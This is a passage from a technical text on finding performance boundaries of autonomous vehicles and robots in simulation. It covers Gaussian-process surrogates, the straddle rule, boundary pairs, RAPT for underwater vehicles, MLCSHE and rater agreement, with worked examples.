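The plain PPO program found no failure in situations 66 and 77, although both contain one. Sitorus and colleagues explain that in situations 44 and 89, the other ships could not have intercepted the ship under test from their starting positions and at their speeds. That geometrical argument is much better evidence of safety than three unsuccessful searches.

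They also changed the system under test so that it turned to port instead of starboard to avoid a collision. The trained program's successes fell from 68 to 19 out of 100, but most of this apparent safety improvement came from using a search program that had learned to attack the old version. After they trained the program for another 10 million steps against both versions, it caused collisions in 55 per cent of situations.

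When a company re-runs an attack program on new software, a fall in the number of failures is meaningful only if the program has had a chance to adapt to that software.

Random testing finds fewer failures than an optimiser's search, but it can put an upper limit on how common failures are. Suppose a tester picks 300 test cases at random from the scenario space and the system passes them all. If 1 per cent of the space consisted of failures, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true share is below 1 per cent. Passing 300 cases chosen by an optimiser does not support the same conclusion, because they may all come from one corner of the space. Random testing can still miss small failure regions. If a region fills a thousandth of the space, 1,000 random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

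When a search finds no failures, the result needs a statement of how much of the space the search covered. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 and lists coverage among the open problems.

### Predicting tests that nobody has run

Testers can rarely run every test case, so a map of the boundary has to rely on predictions for most of the scenario space. These come from a surrogate model, a statistical model that needs little compute and uses the runs made so far to estimate the results of other cases.

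A Gaussian process is a surrogate that gives each prediction its own uncertainty. It assumes that similar test cases have similar margins. Near a completed run, the prediction is close to that run's result and the uncertainty is small. Farther from all completed runs, the prediction approaches a default value and the uncertainty grows.

With a single completed run, the calculation is short. Let y be the margin in that run and δ the distance to the test case that the tester wants to predict. The correlation between the two margins is

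k = exp(−δ² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length scale, controls how far the influence of a run reaches. With a default of zero, the predicted margin is ky and its uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is s√(1 − k²), where s is the uncertainty before any runs.

Suppose the only completed run of the closing-car example has a starting gap of 45 metres, which gives a margin of 5.5 metres. With ℓ set to 10 metres and s to 20, the model predicts:

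| Starting gap | Predicted margin | Uncertainty | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 5.5 m | 0 m | 100% |
| 48 m | 5.3 m | 5.9 m | 81% |
| 55 m | 3.3 m | 15.9 m | 58% |
| 75 m | 0.1 m | 20.0 m | 50% |

Any driver would expect a gap of 75 metres to be safer than one of 45. The model contains no physics, so with no run near that distance it gives 75 metres an even chance of being safe. With more runs, each prediction combines all the results, which requires solving a set of linear equations with one unknown for each run.

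Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to cars early on, in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*. In their simulation, a car with a radar sensor approached the back of a traffic jam on a bend with a 50-metre radius. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam from 5 to 20 km/h and the width of the radar beam from 10 to 25 degrees. They recorded only whether the car collided, so they used Gaussian-process classification, which gives a probability of collision.

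They fitted one model to 90 randomly chosen runs and another to 90 runs spread evenly over each parameter's range, then checked each model on 10 further runs. The first model predicted all 10 correctly and the second predicted 9. The results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because a model that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get all 10 right about once in 18 attempts.

The distance between the two estimated boundaries is a better indication. With 100 runs in each set, the boundaries differed by up to 4.5 units (the distance mixes kilometres per hour and degrees). With 1,000 runs in each, the largest difference fell to 1.25. The estimates converged slowly because Batsch and colleagues chose all the runs in advance, and many were far from the boundary. They proposed concentrating later runs near the boundary.

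### Choosing the next test

The straddle rule does this. For each candidate test case, it uses the predicted margin μ and the uncertainty σ to calculate

1.96σ − |μ − threshold|

and picks the candidate with the highest value. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95 per cent of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. A positive value means that the 95 per cent range straddles the threshold, so the model can't yet say with that confidence whether the system would pass.

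Here are four candidates, with a threshold of zero:

| Candidate | Predicted margin | Uncertainty | 95% range | Straddle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | −1.76 to 2.16 | 1.76 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1.08 to 8.92 | −1.08 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.30 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | −6 | 0.5 | −6.98 to −5.02 | −5.02 |

The rule picks A. Candidate C's predicted margin is even closer to zero, but the model already predicts it to within a few tenths, so running it would add little. B is the most uncertain of the four, but its whole range is on the passing side. D is almost certainly a bad failure, so another run there would hardly change the map.

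A worst-case search minimises μ − 1.96σ, the lower end of the range, so it would pick D, which has by far the lowest value at −6.98.

After each run, the model recalculates its predictions and the rule selects the next test case. If A has a margin of 0.9, the uncertainty shrinks for all nearby test cases and the search moves to another part of the boundary. The rule needs a threshold, so a tester without one has to look for abrupt changes in performance instead, as the Range Adversarial Planning Tool does.

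Tu, Suo and colleagues built the straddle rule into a testing program called GUARD (*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023). They tried it on 10 scenarios, including cut-ins, merging and sudden braking, each with five parameters. They tested a motion planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path, and it passed if the car stayed at least 1 metre from other road users.

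GUARD used 1,000 runs for each scenario. It chose the first 200 where the uncertainty was highest and the other 800 by the straddle rule, with a weight of 0.5 on the uncertainty instead of 1.96. (With that weight, the rule would still choose A in the example above.) Every 50 runs, it adjusted the length scale for each parameter to fit the results so far. At the end, it labelled each test case as a pass or a failure if the model gave that result a probability of at least 70 per cent, and as unknown otherwise.

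Tu and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing the tests:

| Method | Share of the space labelled | Share of real failures labelled as failures | Share of predicted passes that were failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD with the straddle rule | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| GUARD with a worst-case rule | 91.5% | 52.4% | 6.0% |
| Grid with four values per parameter | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |

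Among the cases it labelled, GUARD correctly identified 99.2 per cent of the real passes but only 70.3 per cent of the real failures. It did much better than the grid, but it still missed about 41 per cent of the failing cases, and roughly one in 17 of its predicted passes was actually a failure. Its map is a good guide to where to test next, but it isn't accurate enough to declare a region safe.

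The reported results may also be slightly too favourable. To save computing time, Tu and colleagues checked the labels against values interpolated from a fine grid of simulations instead of running new ones. Interpolation smooths out small irregularities, which could make a method that assumes smoothness look better than it is.

The straddle rule's lead over the worst-case rule is small, and repeated trials varied by about 5 percentage points in the share of failures found. Tu and colleagues suggest that the lead is small because failures filled only a small part of these scenario spaces, so even the worst failures were close to the boundary. If so, the choice of rule should matter more for a system with large failing regions, where a worst-case search can use its runs deep inside one of them.

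A map also helps compare versions. When Tu and colleagues made the planner more aggressive, the share of the space that GUARD labelled as failing rose from 18.5 to 24.0 per cent. Overlaying the two maps showed where the new version performed worse. In one test from those areas, it changed lanes into traffic joining from a slip road and collided, while the original version did not.

### Boundary pairs

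Engineers studying a failure may learn more from a boundary pair than from a complete map of where the system passes and fails. A boundary pair is two nearly identical test cases, one that the system passes and one that it fails. Batsch and colleagues give an example from their traffic-jam simulation. The speeds in the two runs differed by less than half a kilometre per hour, but the car with a radar beam of 11.4 degrees crashed and the one with a beam of 13.3 degrees did not.

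Bisection finds such a pair quickly. In the closing-car example, a tester knows that the car passes with a starting gap of 100 metres and fails with 20. The car passes at the midpoint, 60 metres, so the boundary lies between 20 and 60. The tester keeps halving the interval, with runs at 40, 30, 35, 37.5, 38.75 and 39.375 metres. After seven runs in total, the closest pair is a failure at 39.375 metres and a pass at 40. Testing the whole range at that spacing would take more than 120 runs.

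*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) describes GenBo, a program that uses a similar search. Biagiola and Tonella tested it on Dave-2, a neural network that steers a car from camera images, in a simulator with a single closed track. GenBo changes the car's initial position, direction and speed but not the track. A run counts as a success if the network keeps the car in its lane for 12.5 seconds.

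GenBo works as follows:

1. It takes a state from a drive by an autopilot, which steers using exact knowledge of the track, and makes a slightly altered copy.
2. It runs the network from both states. If the results differ, the two already form a boundary pair. If both succeed, the search continues from them, and otherwise it starts again.
3. It changes the two states together in small steps, moving the car further from the centre of the lane, turning it further from the direction of the road or increasing its speed. This gives a short series of pairs, each harder than the last.
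4. It runs the hardest pair. If both states fail, it bisects the series to look for a pair with opposite results. If both succeed, it makes the pair harder still.

The two states in a pair can differ by at most 0.4 metres, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees. In one pair with the same position and direction, the network kept the car in the lane from a starting speed of about 24 km/h but lost control from about 27 km/h.

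Biagiola and Tonella saved the network at four stages of its training. All four versions could drive the track without an error from the normal starting position, so an ordinary test would have revealed no faults. Across these four networks and the autopilot, GenBo averaged about six boundary pairs per search, compared with about two for the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. For the most fully trained network, the averages were 5.9 and 0.8.

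Boundary pairs also rank systems better than an ordinary pass mark does. The least trained network stayed in its lane from only 20 per cent of the states in which the next least trained one had failed, whereas that second network stayed in its lane from 96 per cent of the states in which the first had failed. This difference supports the earlier warning about re-using one system's tests on another.

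The pairs can also supply training data. Biagiola and Tonella placed the autopilot in the states where the network had failed and recorded how it steered. They discarded any state from which the autopilot also left the lane, which removed failures that might have been unavoidable. They then added the recordings to the original training data and trained the network again from scratch. These are the average success rates on eight tracks that were not part of the training:

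| Network | Before | Retrained on GenBo's pairs | Retrained on the (1+1) algorithm's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved at the third stage | 8.75% | 32.76% | 22.78% |
| Saved at the last stage | 18.75% | 32.50% | 19.52% |

Neither network got worse on the original track. But the averages don't show how widely results varied between tracks. The last-stage network improved from 23 to 78 per cent on one new track and from 70 to 93 on another, but it failed every run on three of the eight tracks both before and after retraining.

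Part of the gain may have come from adding data of a new kind. The autopilot recorded the original data on normal laps, so they contained few examples of a car recovering from a bad position. GenBo also found more pairs than the (1+1) algorithm, so it supplied more new recordings. Biagiola and Tonella did not include a comparison with an equal number of recoveries from randomly chosen bad positions, which would have shown how much the boundary itself contributed. The study also covers just one task, one simulator and one network design.

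### Many parameters and separate failure regions

All of these searches become harder as parameters are added. Five parameters with four values each give 1,024 combinations, about the number of runs in GUARD. Each additional parameter with four values would multiply that number by four.

A Gaussian process doesn't need a grid, but each run still covers a smaller share of the space as parameters are added. If a run gives useful information about a fifth of each parameter's range, it covers 4 per cent of a space with two parameters, 0.03 per cent with five and a ten-millionth with ten. Adding runs soon becomes slow, because the computing time for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs need a thousand times as much computing time. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, simple methods did well with one or two parameters but fell far behind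 GUARD with five. GUARD can't handle categorical parameters, such as the type of vehicle.

A system may also have several unrelated faults. Suppose a car brakes too late at high speed, with a worst margin of −14 metres, and also fails to recognise parked trailers, with a worst margin of −3 metres. A search for the smallest margin will converge on the late braking and may never report the trailers. Restarting the search from different points and keeping a varied set of test cases both help, but neither guarantees that the search reaches every region.

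Maps have the same weakness. *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) reports that a surrogate-based search identified most of the safety boundaries very efficiently but could not always identify all of them. A Gaussian process with a long length scale will predict a pass for a small failing region if the system passed every run around it. Bisection can similarly miss a failure in the middle of a range if the system passes at both ends, because those two runs give no reason to look between them. The AI autopilots that crashed in easy tests after passing harder ones show that such patterns occur.

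### Random results and when to stop

In many simulators, the same test case can give different results on different runs, for example because camera images reach the driving software at slightly different times. Near the boundary, a test case may pass on one run and fail on the next, so the boundary becomes a band in which the chance of failure rises from near zero to near one. The tester must choose an acceptable chance of failure before searching for a single line within that band.

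A single run is unreliable inside that band. If a test case fails 30 per cent of the time, one run has a 70 per cent chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have about a 3 per cent chance. Zhou's search runs each test case only once, even though the front car's braking varies randomly around its set value. Some of the recorded crashes might have been near misses on another run, and vice versa.

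When Biagiola and Tonella's tool, GenBo, finds a boundary pair, it runs both states three more times and keeps the pair if the results differ in at least two of those runs. At the end of the search, it repeats each pair ten times and discards only those whose results never differ. These checks are lenient, because two identical states that each fail half the time would have opposite results in half of all repetitions, and so would have an even chance of passing the first check. A pair that passes both checks is in or near the band, but passing alone does not show that the small difference between the two states caused the failure. To show that, a tester needs enough repetitions to establish that one state fails clearly more often than the other.

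Repetitions use the same budget as the search, so testers have to decide when to stop. These experiments all stopped after a preset number of runs or training steps: 11,000 runs for Zhou's adaptive search, 1,000 per scenario for GUARD and at most 400 for a GenBo search, not counting repetitions. A fixed budget makes comparisons between methods fair, but using it up doesn't show that the search is complete.

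A surrogate allows better stopping rules. A tester can stop when the unknown part of the map falls below an agreed share of the space. If the system seems to have no failures, the tester can continue until the lower end of the predicted range is above the threshold everywhere, a rule that Tu and colleagues credit to earlier work. Both rules depend on the surrogate's assumptions. If the length scale is too long, the uncertainty shrinks too quickly and the search stops too soon. The 95 per cent range also applies to each test case separately, so in a large space some ranges will miss the true value even if the model is sound.

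The tester can check how many of the map's predicted passes are wrong by keeping some runs in reserve. After the search stops, the tester runs 300 test cases picked at random from the predicted passes. If none fails, probably fewer than 1 per cent of the predicted passes are wrong. With a map as accurate as GUARD's, about 18 of the 300 would fail.

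## When there is no agreed threshold for safe behaviour

An unmanned underwater vehicle has to reach a waypoint, avoid obstacles and get to a recovery point before its battery runs out. Partway to the waypoint, a large obstacle blocks the direct route. The vehicle can go the long way round and risk running out of power, or give up and head for the recovery point. Engineers can specify in advance that it must not hit anything, but it is much harder to specify when it should give up, because that depends on how much the mission matters, what the vehicle costs and how well anyone can predict its power use.

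The methods so far compared the system with an agreed limit. Without one, a tester can still search for places where a small change in the scenario makes the vehicle behave differently, and ask people to judge the behaviour on both sides. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example with a single obstacle. With the obstacle at 0.80 on the map's scale, the vehicle collides. At 0.79, the vehicle has room to get past, but its software then estimates that it has too little fuel for the rest of the route, so it turns back.

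The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, finds such places automatically. Test ranges can run only a few trials at sea, so RAPT uses simulations to help them choose which ones.

### Scoring a run without a single number

RAPT evaluates each run with a score tree that the tester supplies, rather than with a single number. The bottom level contains continuous measures, such as the closest distance to an obstacle or the fuel used. Rules combine these into broader results, and the top level contains two yes-or-no scores. Mission success means the vehicle completed its tasks, such as reaching the waypoints. Safety success means it broke no safety rule and reached the recovery point. A run therefore has one of four outcomes: both, mission only, safety only or neither.

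The tree still contains thresholds, such as how close the vehicle must come to a waypoint to count as having reached it. But nobody has to decide in advance how to weigh completing a mission against breaking a safety rule.

Two runs in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) show how hard that decision can be. The simulated vehicle had to survey three areas and surface in a transmission area during a set time window, with barriers in its way. In one run, it used too much fuel trying to get past the barriers and couldn't finish the mission, but it got home without breaking a safety rule. In the other, the time window was shorter, so it left for the transmission area earlier, saved fuel and completed the mission. On the way home, it got stuck between the barriers and a no-go area, and as its fuel ran low, its emergency rules sent it through the no-go area.

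Which run was better depends on what the no-go area protects. A weighted sum would have fixed the answer before anyone had seen the two runs.

### Choosing the next run

RAPT's early test mission was simpler. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated vehicle that had to cross a 2-kilometre area to a goal and then go to a recovery point. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, could be anywhere in the area, and the scenario's six parameters were their east and north coordinates. The vehicle detected obstacles by sonar and headed for the recovery point whenever it estimated that the distance left was more than its battery could cover. Mullins and colleagues kept the vehicle's software naive so that the mission would contain boundaries to find.

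RAPT starts with a batch of simulations and then favours places where the scores change sharply and earlier runs are sparse. The 2017 version used a Gaussian process, the surrogate model described earlier, and multiplied the slope of its predictions by their uncertainty. A later version needs much less computation because it looks only at the nearest completed runs. It gives each candidate test case the value

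(disagreement between the nearest runs)<sup>g</sup> × (average distance to them)<sup>v</sup>

where the tester sets g and v to favour either known boundaries or unexplored areas. For yes-or-no scores, disagreement is the share of pairs among the nearest runs that had different results. With g and v both set to 1 and five neighbours, some invented candidates would compare as follows:

| Candidate | Nearest five runs | Disagreement | Average distance | Value |
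|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 passes, 2 failures | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| B | 4 passes, 1 failure | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| C | 3 passes, 2 failures | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| D | 5 passes | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

RAPT would pick B. C is just as close to a boundary as A, but earlier runs have already covered that spot. The formula gives D a value of zero because its neighbours all have the same result, even though D is in the emptiest part of the space. This is a weakness of the formula, since a small pocket of failures there could go unnoticed.

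### Sorting runs and pairing neighbours

After the simulations, RAPT sorts the runs into kinds of behaviour. With yes-or-no scores, each combination of results is one kind. For continuous scores, it uses mean-shift clustering, which repeatedly moves each score to the average of the scores within a certain distance of it. Scores that end up in the same place form a cluster.

Suppose six vehicles came within 0, 10, 20, 700, 720 and 1,400 metres of the goal. With a clustering distance of 100 metres, the method finds three clusters: vehicles that reached the goal, vehicles that turned back halfway and one that hardly set out. The method doesn't need a threshold for how close is close enough, but someone still has to choose the clustering distance. At 800 metres, the vehicles that turned back halfway end up in the same cluster as those that reached the goal.

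RAPT next separates runs that behaved alike but lie in different parts of the scenario space. It then finds each run's nearest neighbour with a different kind of behaviour and keeps the two as a boundary pair if they are close enough.

Nobody knows where the true boundaries of the underwater mission are, so Mullins and colleagues checked the method on three mathematical functions with known boundaries. They compared clustering with a simpler method that keeps only the runs where the score changes most steeply, the top 10 per cent. Precision is the share of the runs a method picked that really were near a boundary, and recall is the share of the runs near a boundary that it picked:

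| Test function | Steepest 10%: precision | Steepest 10%: recall | Clustering: precision | Clustering: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, mostly smooth output | 75.6% | 57.6% | 50.2% | 86.1% |
| Two inputs, output in steps | 96.6% | 33.4% | 100% | 87.7% |
| Three inputs, output in steps | 83.8% | 89.2% | 100% | 60.5% |

Neither method is always better. On the smooth function, clustering found most of the boundary runs, but half of the runs it picked were not boundary runs. Mullins and colleagues conclude that clustering has better precision and recall when the output changes in steps. Their figures support this for two inputs but not for three, where clustering missed almost 40 per cent of the boundary runs and the simpler method missed 11 per cent.

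The functions were also much easier to cover than a real mission. The three-input test used 15,000 evenly spread runs. Covering the six parameters of the underwater mission at the same density would take 225 million runs.

Having more parameters also makes the pairs harder to interpret. The mission with the barriers had 18 parameters, and RAPT obtained 883,000 usable runs of it. Even so, two runs only 0.01 apart on Mullins's distance measure could differ by 27 minutes in start time or by 457 metres in the position of a small obstacle. The runs in a pair may therefore differ in many ways, and an engineer has to work out which difference mattered. RAPT helps by estimating how sensitive the result is to each parameter. In the pair with the different transmission windows, the vehicle never went near several of the obstacles whose positions differed, so Mullins could rule them out.

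### When noise blurs the boundary

The early simulations gave the same result every time. To make them more realistic, Mullins and colleagues added random currents and drift in the inertial navigation system, which estimates the vehicle's position from its movements. The vehicle had to explore two small areas while avoiding an obstacle and a no-go area. Its sonar could detect the obstacle but not the no-go area, which it could avoid only if it knew its own position. The team generated 40,000 test cases by varying the start time and the positions of the obstacle and no-go area, and ran each case ten times.

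In three runs of one test case, the vehicle took much the same route but had three different outcomes: complete success, safety success only and mission success only. Small errors in its estimated position made it clip the no-go area in one run and miss an area it had to explore in another.

To see how such noise affects the search, they built artificial functions with the same kind of blur, a band around each boundary where results from the two sides mixed. They could make this band wider. When it was narrow, RAPT's search found the boundaries better than a Sobol design, which spreads runs evenly over the space. This advantage shrank as the band widened. When the band's standard deviation reached 0.35, it covered the whole space, and RAPT was spreading its runs as evenly as the Sobol design. Even coverage is a sensible fallback when the results contain no pattern to follow, but the experiment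 showed RAPT doing this only on artificial functions, not on the vehicle simulation.

Mullins also tested random failures scattered over the whole space. These are harder to handle because a single odd result makes the area around it look like a boundary. The search got steeply worse as the rate of these failures rose from zero to 10 per cent, but it still did better than covering the space evenly.

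In the vehicle simulation, increasing the navigation drift to 1 metre per second blurred the pass-fail boundaries until almost everything counted as a boundary. The researchers instead drew boundaries from two continuous measures, the distance to the waypoint and the distance to the recovery point. These boundaries hardly moved, even when the drift made the vehicle consistently miss its target. A classifier could separate the two sides of the continuous boundaries equally well at every level of drift, but it ended up no better than chance on the pass-fail boundaries.

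Suppose a vehicle passes if it comes within 50 metres of a waypoint. If it carries on with the mission, it ends up between 20 and 80 metres away, depending on the drift. If it turns back early, it stays about 1,500 metres away. Drift can change a pass into a failure, but it can't make a vehicle that carried on look like one that turned back.

Mullins and colleagues compare a boundary pair from the pass-fail scores with one from the continuous measures. In the first pair, the vehicle follows almost the same route in both runs but touches the no-go area in only one. In the second, it turns for the recovery point at a different time in each run. An engineer studying the vehicle's decisions learns much more from the second pair.

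The continuous boundaries looked the same when the vehicle consistently missed its target as when it was working. They show that its decisions are stable, but a tester also needs the pass-fail results to judge whether its navigation is good enough.

### Finding the measure that shows the change

A search on pass-fail scores can also overlook a change in the vehicle's decision. In one of the 40,000 test cases, the vehicle was equally likely to get home safely or hit an obstacle on the way back. Small errors in its position estimate determined whether it calculated that it had enough fuel to go on. There was nothing in its way on the outward journey, so Mullins traced the difference to the tide, which was strongest between two and three in the morning. The vehicle's closest distance to the survey area varied sharply, but the mission score varied less than it did where the vehicle merely drifted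 off course, so a search guided by that score would have put its runs elsewhere.

The tester can't know beforehand which of many measures will reveal such a change. The underwater mission had 66 measures at the bottom of its tree, and clustering on all of them at once took about two hours. RAPT instead works down the tree, clustering the runs by the top scores, then splitting each cluster by the scores one level down, and so on. For example, if safety success requires both avoiding obstacles and reaching the recovery point, the cluster of safety failures splits into runs that hit an obstacle, runs that never reached the recovery point and runs that did both. The clusters get smaller at each level, so the process takes about 20 seconds. Afterwards, RAPT can merge the small clusters to show the boundary for any single measure.

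In one data set of about 850,000 runs, this produced 153 kinds of behaviour. At five minutes per example, a person could review one example of each kind in about 13 hours, but could not feasibly view all the runs.

Searching on only the top scores puts few runs near these inner boundaries, while searching on every measure spreads the runs too thinly. Mullins recommends searching on the top scores first, picking out any interesting inner boundaries, and then running a new search on the measures that revealed them.

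### A boundary defined by the chance of failure

When results are random, another option is to define the boundary by the chance of failure. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope). A region of the scenario space counts as unsafe if more than a chosen share, p, of the cases in it break a safety rule. The boundary is where the share of cases that break the rule is about p.

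They argue that a pair of runs with one pass and one failure need not be near this boundary. If 2 per cent of runs fail at random throughout a region, a tester can find such pairs anywhere in it, even though its failure rate is well below a limit of 10 per cent.

To score a test case, MLCSHE looks at all completed runs within a certain distance and counts the unsafe ones. From these it calculates a confidence interval with a lower end L and an upper end U, and takes the end that is farther from p:

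score = max(|U − p|, |L − p|) / max(p, 1 − p)

The search minimises this score. With p set to 10 per cent and a 95 per cent interval, three examples work out as follows:

| Runs nearby | Unsafe | 95% interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 0.223 |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 0.055 |
| 200 | 100 | 43.1% to 56.9% | 0.521 |

In each of the first two rows, exactly a tenth of the runs are unsafe, but the second row scores better because it has more runs.

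Sharifi and colleagues tried MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They wanted to know which obstacle-detection errors would be dangerous in which situations, whatever detector the car used, so that a safety monitor could watch for them. They varied both the scenario and the detector's output, which could include up to two invented obstacles moving across the camera image. The combined search had 29 parameters. MLCSHE splits it in two. It improves a group of scenarios and a group of detector outputs separately, and combines members of both for each simulation.

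Each search had 1,300 simulations. The table gives the average number of boundary cases found over ten searches, counting only cases at least 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Score below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

MLCSHE found far more varied cases except at the strictest setting, where only the genetic algorithm found any. However, even a score of 0.05 describes the boundary only roughly. With a 95 per cent interval, a case needs about 160 neighbours, an eighth of all the simulations in a search, to reach that score. The neighbourhoods must therefore be large, so averaging could hide a small dangerous area.

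The estimate also combines two kinds of failure. A failure rate of 10 per cent could mean that every nearby case fails one time in ten, or that a tenth of the cases always fail and the rest never do. Repeating individual cases would distinguish the two, which matters because they are likely to need different remedies.

MLCSHE still needs agreed limits. An expert has to choose p, and Sharifi and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. They based that distance on a rule of thumb for stopping in a queue, so a gap of 2 metres would pass even at 108 km/h. The method adds a way to apply such a limit when the same situation sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

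### Looking for jumps without a specification

Boundary value exploration, a method from ordinary software testing, needs no pass mark or description of what the program should do. The tester compares two similar inputs and divides the difference in output by the difference in input. Large values show where the program's behaviour changes abruptly.

Suppose a tester varies the underwater vehicle's starting charge and records how close it gets to its waypoint:

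| Starting charge | Closest distance | Change per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,440 m | |
| 21% | 1,420 m | 20 m |
| 22% | 10 m | 1,410 m |
| 23% | 10 m | 0 m |

The vehicle's behaviour changes somewhere between 21 and 22 per cent. Testing in smaller steps shows whether this is a jump or a steep slope. With steps of a tenth of a percentage point, a steady slope would still give a change of about 1,410 metres per point. A jump would give up to 14,100 metres per point, because the whole change happens within one step.

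The engineers can then compare the jumps with what they expected. A jump at 22 per cent may be the reserve they programmed, while another at 60 per cent would need an explanation. If the vehicle should refuse to set out below 15 per cent but no jump appears there, the rule probably isn't working.

The method works on any output for which the tester can define a distance, and the choice of distance determines what it finds. For text, a common distance is the number of characters that have to change. By this count, "go" and "no-go" are three apart, while two reports of the same success at 10:41:07 and 10:52:36 are four apart. In vehicle software, a small random effect early in a run can also grow into a large difference later, so a tester has to repeat both inputs before treating a jump as real.

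### Comparing related runs and rival systems

Even when nobody can say what the right behaviour is in a single run, people often agree on how two runs should compare. Metamorphic testing checks such relations. For example, adding a parked car far from the route shouldn't change how an automated car drives, and starting with more battery shouldn't make an underwater vehicle less likely to get home.

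Some results described earlier break relations of this kind. One of the AI autopilots crashed in an easy merging test after passing a harder one. In the underwater mission with the barriers, the vehicle with the longer transmission window was the one that failed to complete its mission. Extra time should not make a mission harder, so an engineer could flag that pair for investigation without deciding when the vehicle ought to give up. (The two runs also differed slightly in other ways, so a proper check would change only the window.)

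The relations can be wrong even when they seem obvious. The collision regulations require ships that meet head-on to turn to starboard, so a correct ship would fail a test that checks for a mirror-image manoeuvre in a mirror-image situation. Because of randomness, the tester also has to allow for some difference between runs, and if the tolerance is too wide, real faults will pass.

Differential testing means running the same test case on two systems, or two versions of one, and checking whether their behaviour differs. In Hauer and colleagues' experiment with three lane-changing systems, for example, a gentler speed controller reduced the smallest margin in one test case by nearly 25 metres. A difference that large would deserve attention whatever the required distance was.

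When two systems disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, and both can be wrong even when they agree. The AI autopilots all did badly at yield signs, so comparing them with each other could have missed much of the problem. A new version may also differ from the old one by design. The method is best at narrowing a large number of runs to the few that somebody needs to investigate.

### When safety depends on who is asked

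The safe limit for a household robot may depend on the household. Suppose a robot carries a cup of hot tea past a small child without touching anyone or spilling anything. Some parents would accept a distance of half a metre, while others would want the robot to wait until the child has left the room. Testers cannot settle this by calculating the robot's stopping distance, so they have to ask people and find out how far they agree.

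The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two people give the same answer, but it can be misleading when most cases are safe. Suppose two raters watch 100 clips:

| | Second rater: safe | Second rater: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: safe | 84 | 6 |
| First rater: unsafe | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 clips. But each called 90 per cent of the clips safe, so they would agree on about 82 even if they answered at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

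κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 16 clips that at least one rater called unsafe, both called only four unsafe. A test would give different failures depending on which rater's answers it used as its oracle.

With more raters, a tester can vary the distance and record what share of people call each run unsafe. The result looks like the band of uncertain outcomes around a performance boundary, but the cause may be different. If half the raters object at 60 centimetres, every rater may be unsure about that distance, or half may want at least 1 metre and the others only 30 centimetres. Asking each person about the same clip twice helps separate these explanations, because people who are unsure will often change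 their answers.

If people are merely unsure, a robot that keeps a somewhat larger distance will satisfy most of them. If they want different distances, their average of 65 centimetres would be too close for one group and needlessly cautious for the other, and it may be better to let each household set the distance, above some minimum.

### Sharp changes and dangerous ones

Many sharp changes are harmless. If a vehicle passes an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next, its route changes completely, but both routes may be equally safe. Other changes are sharp only because the score has a threshold.

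When the RAPT team prepared sea trials for November 2017, it had about 123,000 completed simulations of a mission with 13 parameters. Most of the boundary pairs were minor variations of one route, with the vehicle just touching a no-go area in one run and just missing it in the other. The trial plan had room for only five pairs, so the team looked through the inner boundaries and chose five that showed different behaviour. In one pair, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint that was too close to a no-go area, but when the no-go area was slightly farther away, it tried to reach the waypoint and entered the area. The team left out pairs that repeated the same behaviour in another order, as well as some that came from random software faults, which it considered important but had no time to test properly.

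The opposite problem, a dangerous region with no sharp edge, is harder to notice. In the closing-car example, the margin falls steadily as the starting gap shrinks, so a search for abrupt changes in the margin would not detect the point where the car starts to break the one-second rule. The edge appears only after somebody chooses the rule and uses it to turn the margin into a pass or a failure.

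A system that is always dangerous may have no edge. If an underwater vehicle passes 2 metres from divers in every run, all the runs fall into one cluster and there are no pairs to report. The same happens if the score tree contains no measure of the distance to divers, because RAPT can only detect changes in the measures it is given. Mullins and colleagues leave the choice of measures to experts in the vehicle and its mission.

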